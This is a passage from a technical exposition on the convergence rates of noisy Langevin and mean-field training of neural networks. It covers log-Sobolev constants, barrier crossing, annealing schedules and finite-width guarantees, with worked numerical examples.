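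For the linear neurons θx, every proximal Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian of variance 1/(βλ), so α = βλ and the guaranteed rate is 2λ at every temperature, or 0.2 when λ = 0.1. If the neurons start with the right variance but the wrong mean, the gap falls like e^(−2.2t), which is 11 times the guaranteed rate. The upper half of the entropy bound was too large by the same factor of 11 for this kind of error. If the neurons start with the right mean but far too large a variance, the gap falls at a rate close to 0.2, because only weight decay reduces the variance. The theorem therefore gives the best rate that holds for every starting distribution.

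### What low temperature costs

For nonlinear neurons α depends strongly on β. The usual estimate starts from the Gaussian that weight decay alone would produce, with α = βλ, and treats the loss as a perturbation. Holley and Stroock showed that if a perturbation changes the logarithm of a density by amounts that span a range r, it lowers α by a factor of at most e^r. Suppose that neuron outputs lie between −K and K and the loss is logistic. The loss part of βΨ then spans a range of at most 2Kβ, and Chizat obtains

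α ≥ βλ exp(−2Kβ).

For the logistic loss, the guaranteed rate 2αT is 2λ exp(−2Kβ). With K = 1 and λ = 0.1, the time scale 1/(2αT) is about 37 at β = 1, 2 billion at β = 10 and 10⁸⁷ at β = 100. For the squared loss, with labels between −K′ and K′, the exponent is −2K(K + K′)β.

These numbers are bounds, and training may be much faster. But no argument can remove the exponential for all energies, because a fixed energy with two separate minima is a special case of the theory, and there the slowness is real. Take a single weight with

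L(θ) = 0.1 (1 − θ²)²,

which has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height 0.1 between them. Without noise the weight never crosses. With noise it must climb against the gradient, and the average waiting time is roughly

(2π/√(k₀k₁)) × exp(βh),

where h is the height of the barrier, k₀ the curvature at the bottom of the well and k₁ the size of the (negative) curvature at the top. This is the Eyring–Kramers formula, and it becomes exact as β grows. In the example k₀ = 0.8 and k₁ = 0.4, so the prefactor is 11. At β = 100 the exponential is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the average wait is 245,000 units of time, or 24 million updates with a step size of 0.01. At β = 1,000 the exponential is e¹⁰⁰ and the wait is about 3 × 10⁴⁴.

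Settling inside one valley takes only a few units of time. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, describe two separate time scales. The weights soon reach a metastable state, which looks like equilibrium within the valley where they started, and the valleys exchange probability only much later. Until then, the share of runs in each valley depends on the starting weights and not on the valleys' depth or width, so the formulas for p_A/p_B in the earlier sections do not apply.

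A run does not always need to cross between minima. The two-weight network f(x) = u·v·x with weight decay λ has two balanced minima, which differ only in the signs of the weights. The barrier between them is (1 − λ)²/2, which is 0.405 at λ = 0.1, so at β = 100 crossing takes a time of order e^40.5, or 4 × 10¹⁷. A run therefore never comes near the Gibbs distribution over the whole network's weights, but it loses nothing by staying at one minimum because both compute the same function. The same holds for minima of a wider network that differ only in the order of the neurons.

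### Landscapes without bad minima

If gradient descent alone always finds the minimum, a little noise should not slow it down. Chewi and Stromme (2024), in *The ballistic limit of the log-Sobolev constant equals the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant*, make this exact. An energy satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant k if

L(θ) − L_min ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2k)

for every θ. Under gradient descent in continuous time, L − L_min then decays at least as fast as e^(−2kt), and the largest such k gives the best rate that holds for every start. The energy need not be convex, but every stationary point must be a global minimum. The log-Sobolev inequality has the same form, with the relative entropy in place of the energy and distributions in place of points.

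Their theorem assumes that L has a unique minimiser and that the sum of its second derivatives is at most a constant times 1 + ‖∇L‖². Then

α/β → k as β → ∞,

where k is the best PL constant. The Langevin rate 2αT therefore tends to 2k, the rate of gradient descent. Consider the non-convex energy θ² + 3 sin²θ, whose only stationary point is zero. Its curvature there is 8, but its slope flattens near |θ| = 2.2, and the best k is only about 0.18. At low temperature the guaranteed decay is thus e^(−0.35t), set by the slowest stretch of the whole landscape.

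Chewi and Stromme also treat the Poincaré inequality, which is weaker than the log-Sobolev inequality and bounds the variance of any function of the weights by that function's average squared slope. In the same limit, the Poincaré constant depends only on the smallest curvature at the minimiser, which is 8 in the example. This constant describes how fast small departures from equilibrium die out, whereas the log-Sobolev constant covers every starting distribution.

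Networks rarely have a unique minimiser, and the theorem fails without one. If the minimisers form a ring, the gradient brings the weights to the ring quickly, but only noise moves them around it. On a ring of radius 1, the angle diffuses with variance 2T per unit of time, and any unevenness in its distribution decays like e^(−Tt), so the time needed is proportional to β = 1/T.

Gong and colleagues assume that every stationary point other than the minimisers is a local maximum, that the PL inequality holds near the minimisers, and that the energy grows at infinity. In two or more dimensions, the minimisers then form one connected set, a smooth closed surface without edges. If this surface is more than a point, they prove that at low enough temperature the Poincaré constant stays above a positive number that depends on the surface's shape but not on T. Langevin dynamics therefore comes close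 to equilibrium in a time of order β, up to logarithmic factors.

The table gives the order of magnitude of the time to equilibrium, leaving out constant factors.

| Energy | Growth with β | β = 100 | β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one minimiser, PL inequality holds | none | 1 | 1 |
| minimisers form a ring | β | 100 | 1,000 |
| two minima, barrier of 0.1 | exp(0.1β) | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Real losses only partly fit the first two rows. The assumptions of Gong and colleagues exclude saddle points, which networks have many of, and surfaces that extend to infinity, like the hyperbola uv = 1 without weight decay. Saddle points alone need not make training exponentially slow, however. Chewi and Stromme review work showing that if an energy has a single local minimum and is properly curved at its other stationary points, the log-Sobolev constant does not shrink exponentially with β, and the guaranteed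 time grows at most in proportion to β.

The one comparable result for wide networks is local. In *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach*, Wang, Mousavi-Hosseini and Chizat (2024) study a network whose output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, as in the work of Takakura and Suzuki. The target is a single neuron, the input distribution is the same in every direction, and the activation is smooth and increasing, such as the sigmoid. If β is above a threshold polynomial in the input dimension and 1/λ, the log-Sobolev constant of the minimiser ρ* does not depend on β, λ or the dimension, whereas the generic bound on it is exponentially small in β. Once the neurons are close to ρ*, the remaining time is therefore proportional to β, but there is no estimate of how long they take to get close.

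### Lowering the temperature during training

Since high temperatures cross barriers quickly and low ones give small losses, one can start hot and cool down. This is simulated annealing. Chizat proves that it works for wide networks with the schedule

T = c/log t.

At temperature T, probability crosses a barrier of height h at a rate of about exp(−h/T), which is t^(−h/c) under the schedule T = c/log t. If c is larger than h, the rate sums to infinity over an infinite run, so neurons can keep crossing the barrier indefinitely. If c is smaller than h, the sum is finite, and some neurons may stay on the wrong side forever. Faster cooling can trap neurons in the same way, so no schedule can improve on logarithmic cooling for energies with barriers.

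The theorem assumes that α is at least a constant times exp(−h/T) at every temperature, which the Holley–Stroock estimate provides with h = 2K for the logistic loss. For c > h, the free energy F then approaches the minimum for the current temperature about as fast as t^(−(1−h/c)). But that minimum itself approaches the lowest value of G, the loss plus weight decay, only as fast as the temperature falls, and the final guarantee is

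G(ρ_t) − inf G ≤ C (log log t)/(log t).

Increasing the training time from 10⁶ to 10¹² lowers the fraction only from 0.19 to 0.12. In the double-well example with c = 0.12, the schedule reaches T = 0.01 at time e¹², or about 160,000, and T = 0.001 at e¹²⁰. Cooling slowly enough to reach the minimiser reliably takes about as long as training at the final temperature from the start.

People cool much faster in practice, and it often helps. Chizat moved 50 particles on a two-dimensional torus so that their distribution would match ten fixed target points. The schedule, which the theorem does not cover, kept the temperature proportional to one over the number of steps and switched the noise off after 800 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the final objective was lower than with noiseless training, which got stuck in poorer local minima.

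Wang and colleagues cool in stages instead, adapting a method that others had devised for classification. The energy of a hidden neuron is then −½λa², where the output weight a is proportional to the remaining error. As the objective J falls, the errors shrink and the energy landscape becomes shallower. The log-Sobolev constant at a distribution ρ is accordingly at least of order

exp(−L₀βJ(ρ)/λ),

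where L₀ bounds the size of the neurons' outputs. The exponent contains the product βJ, so whenever J has halved, β can double without slowing convergence. The schedule does this, doubling β at every stage and lengthening the stages roughly in proportion.

The guarantee is that J comes within a fixed percentage, such as 1 per cent, of its lowest value J*. When the network can fit the data, J* is proportional to λ for small λ. Reaching this accuracy at a constant temperature requires β of order 1/λ, which gives a time bound of order exp(c/λ²). The logarithmic schedule does no better. Lowering the temperature in stages reduces the bound to exp((c/λ) log(1/λ)). With c = 1 in both bounds and λ = 0.1, these are about 10⁴³ and 10¹⁰. The staged bound is still exponential in 1/λ, and the method does not converge to J* itself.

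The restriction to optimal output weights matters for the convergence theorem, which requires smoothness and a uniform log-Sobolev constant. Wang and colleagues show that, for a broad class of formulations that train the output weights alongside the hidden ones, these two conditions can hold together only if weight decay is strong.

### Networks of finite width

All these rates are for the infinitely wide network. Mei and colleagues (2018) bound the difference between this network and one with N neurons, but their bound contains the factor e^(Ct), where t is the training time, so N must grow exponentially with t to keep the bound small. The guaranteed training time grows exponentially with β, so combining the two results requires a width doubly exponential in β.

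Later work removes or slows this growth. For noisy training, Chen, Ren and Wang, and Nitanda and others (2025), use log-Sobolev inequalities to bound the difference uniformly in time. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results. For noiseless training, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) prove a bound that grows only polynomially with time, under stability and local convexity assumptions that networks may not satisfy.

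One can also ask, without going through the infinite network, how fast N neurons converge to their own network-level distribution, exp(−NβG)/Z. The Holley–Stroock estimate is useless for this, because the loss term NβG spans a range proportional to N. Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang (2024), in *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics*, prove a log-Sobolev constant α that does not depend on N. They construct a map that carries a standard Gaussian to the network-level distribution and stretches distances by at most a factor S, so α is at least 1/S². Their argument uses Nitanda's result that the N neurons are close to independent draws from ρ*. It covers ReLU neurons with fixed output weights if the slope of the loss is bounded.

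The linear example is consistent with this. Its network-level distribution has variance 1/(βλ) in every direction except that of the average weight, where the variance is smaller. So α = βλ for every N ≥ 2, as in the infinite network.

The new constant S can still be very large. Up to factors that depend on the loss and the neurons, the bound on its logarithm contains the terms β/λ and β²/λ³, and the second is 10⁷ at β = 100 and λ = 0.1. This improves on an earlier proof, which had a double exponential, but the theorem does not predict the training time of any actual network.

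Independence from N also requires a convex objective. *A criterion on the free energy for log-Sobolev inequalities* (Bauerschmidt, Bodineau and Dagallier, 2025) explains that if the free energy of an interacting particle system has local minima besides the global one, the log-Sobolev constant should vanish as N grows. With convex interactions, the constant stays bounded away from zero at every temperature.

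The two successive layers of linear neurons described earlier, whose loss is not convex, are an example of this effect. For λ = 0.1, a free-energy barrier of height 0.405 separates their two minimisers. All N neurons in each layer must move together to cross the barrier, so the waiting time is of order exp(0.405Nβ), or about 10¹⁷⁶ for N = 100 and β = 10.

### Why the order of the limits matters

Theorems about wide noisy networks involve limits in which the width N, the training time t and the inverse temperature β go to infinity, and the result can depend on the order in which these limits are taken.

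Suppose a single weight starts in a well 0.1 below the top of a barrier, and the well on the other side is 0.2 below the top. Where the weight ends up depends on how the training time t and the inverse temperature β grow. If β goes to infinity first, training becomes gradient descent and the weight stays in the shallow well forever. If t goes to infinity first, the weight follows the Gibbs distribution, which for large β is concentrated in the deep well. If both grow together, with t = exp(cβ), the weight stays in the shallow well for c below 0.1 and reaches the deep one for c above 0.1.

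The order in which N and t go to infinity matters for the two linear layers when the starting weights have mean zero. As noted earlier, the output of the infinitely wide network then stays at zero, while that of a finite network eventually moves away. The finite network's average weights start at order 1/√N and at first grow like e^(0.9t), so they reach order 1 after a time of about 0.56 log N, which is 3.8 for N = 1,000 and 7.7 for a million. The output then settles near 0.9, so the limit is 0.9 if t goes to infinity first and 0 if N does. The deviation from the infinite network grows like e^(0.9t)/√N, the same form as in the bound of Mei and colleagues, so the exponential factor in that bound cannot be removed for non-convex objectives.

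For a two-layer network with a convex loss, weight decay and bounded smooth neurons, N and t can go to infinity in either order at a fixed temperature, because the bounds are uniform. But β must go to infinity last, since the constants in those bounds get worse as β grows. Taking β to infinity first, at any width, gives noiseless training, which can stop at a poor solution, as it did in the 800-neuron simulation by Mei and colleagues.

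### Low loss without equilibrium

The usual goal of training a network is a low loss. Reaching the Gibbs distribution is only one way to guarantee that, and it can take a long time. In *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity*, Lytras, Makras and Sabanis (2026) analyse noisy training for energies with kinks and steeply growing gradients, using an update that shrinks large gradients smoothly. Their error bound depends exponentially on β in general, but only polynomially under an additional condition of PL type. They attribute the exponential largely to their proof, which derives the guarantee on the loss from a guarantee on the distribution. A variant of the algorithm trained a small language model about as well as two standard optimisers, so the bound is a poor guide to how fast the loss falls in practice.

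In October 2026, Tsipory and colleagues analysed deep networks of finite width without relying on convergence to the minimiser, for two reasons. The log-Sobolev constant worsens exponentially as β grows, and the standard bound on the excess loss, of order (number of weights) × log(β)/β, is uninformative unless β exceeds the number of weights. The older guarantees are therefore useful only at temperatures where convergence is exponentially slow.

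The networks are fully connected, with a fixed number of hidden layers of N neurons each, no bias terms, and the standard scaling that makes outputs of order one at initialisation. The activation is bounded and smooth, like tanh, and the loss is half the mean squared error on n examples. The inputs all have the same norm, and their random features at initialisation must be linearly independent across examples. The labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary. Training follows Langevin dynamics in continuous time, with the weight decay chosen so that the Gaussian starting distribution p₀ is also the prior. The Gibbs density is then proportional to exp(−βL)p₀, where L is the loss without weight decay.

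The proof derives a PL inequality from the neural tangent kernel, the n × n matrix whose entries are the inner products ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ) of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least k, then ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2kL/n, and the loss decays exponentially apart from the effect of the noise. At the start of training, this eigenvalue is at least a constant times N, except with a probability of order exp(−cN/(n log n)). Most earlier proofs control the kernel during training by showing that the weights hardly move, but this does not hold for noisy training.

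Tsipory and colleagues use the second law of thermodynamics instead: the relative entropy to the Gibbs distribution never rises under the dynamics. Writing this out for p₀ and for the density p_t at time t gives

KL(p_t‖p₀) ≤ β × (average loss at the start − average loss at time t).

The right-hand side is at most β times the initial loss, however long training lasts. An event whose initial probability is far below e^(−β) therefore stays unlikely. A bad kernel is such an event if N is much larger than βn log n. The paper uses a sharper version with Rényi divergences, which also controls averages. The Gibbs distribution is only a reference here, and the distribution of the weights need not come close to it.

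The theorem requires β to be at least of order n and N at least of order βn, up to logarithmic factors. For all t, the expected loss is then at most

L_∞ + (initial loss − L_∞) exp(−c(N/n)t).

The exponent does not contain β. The floor L_∞ is of order n/β with one hidden layer and n²/β with more, plus a term that is negligible when the network is wide enough. The quadratic formula d/(2β) suggests the n/β floor if d counts only the directions in which the loss curves, because there are at most n of these at an exact fit.

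Reaching a fixed small loss thus takes a width of order n² with one hidden layer and n³ with several. Proofs for noiseless training need only n^(5/3) and n², so the noise helps the proof but does not reduce the width it requires. The requirement β ≥ n, however, cannot be relaxed much if training is to fit arbitrary labels. A 2025 bound by Harel and colleagues limits the gap between test and training loss at every time to about √(β × initial loss/(2n)). If β were much smaller than n, this gap would be small, so a network that fit random labels would also predict random labels on new examples, which is impossible.

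Tsipory and colleagues also show that, for one hidden layer, switching off the noise after a suitable time brings the loss to zero with high probability if the input dimension grows more slowly than √n. In their experiments with one hidden layer, at β = 10n, 50n and 100n, the loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β. The gradients of the output turned well away from their starting directions, so the training was not lazy.

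The method does not extend to networks whose output is scaled by 1/N, the scaling that the neuron-level theory relies on. With this scaling, weight decay adds a term to the floor that forces β to be at least of order nN. But controlling the kernel requires N to be at least of order βn, and no choice of N and β satisfies both conditions.
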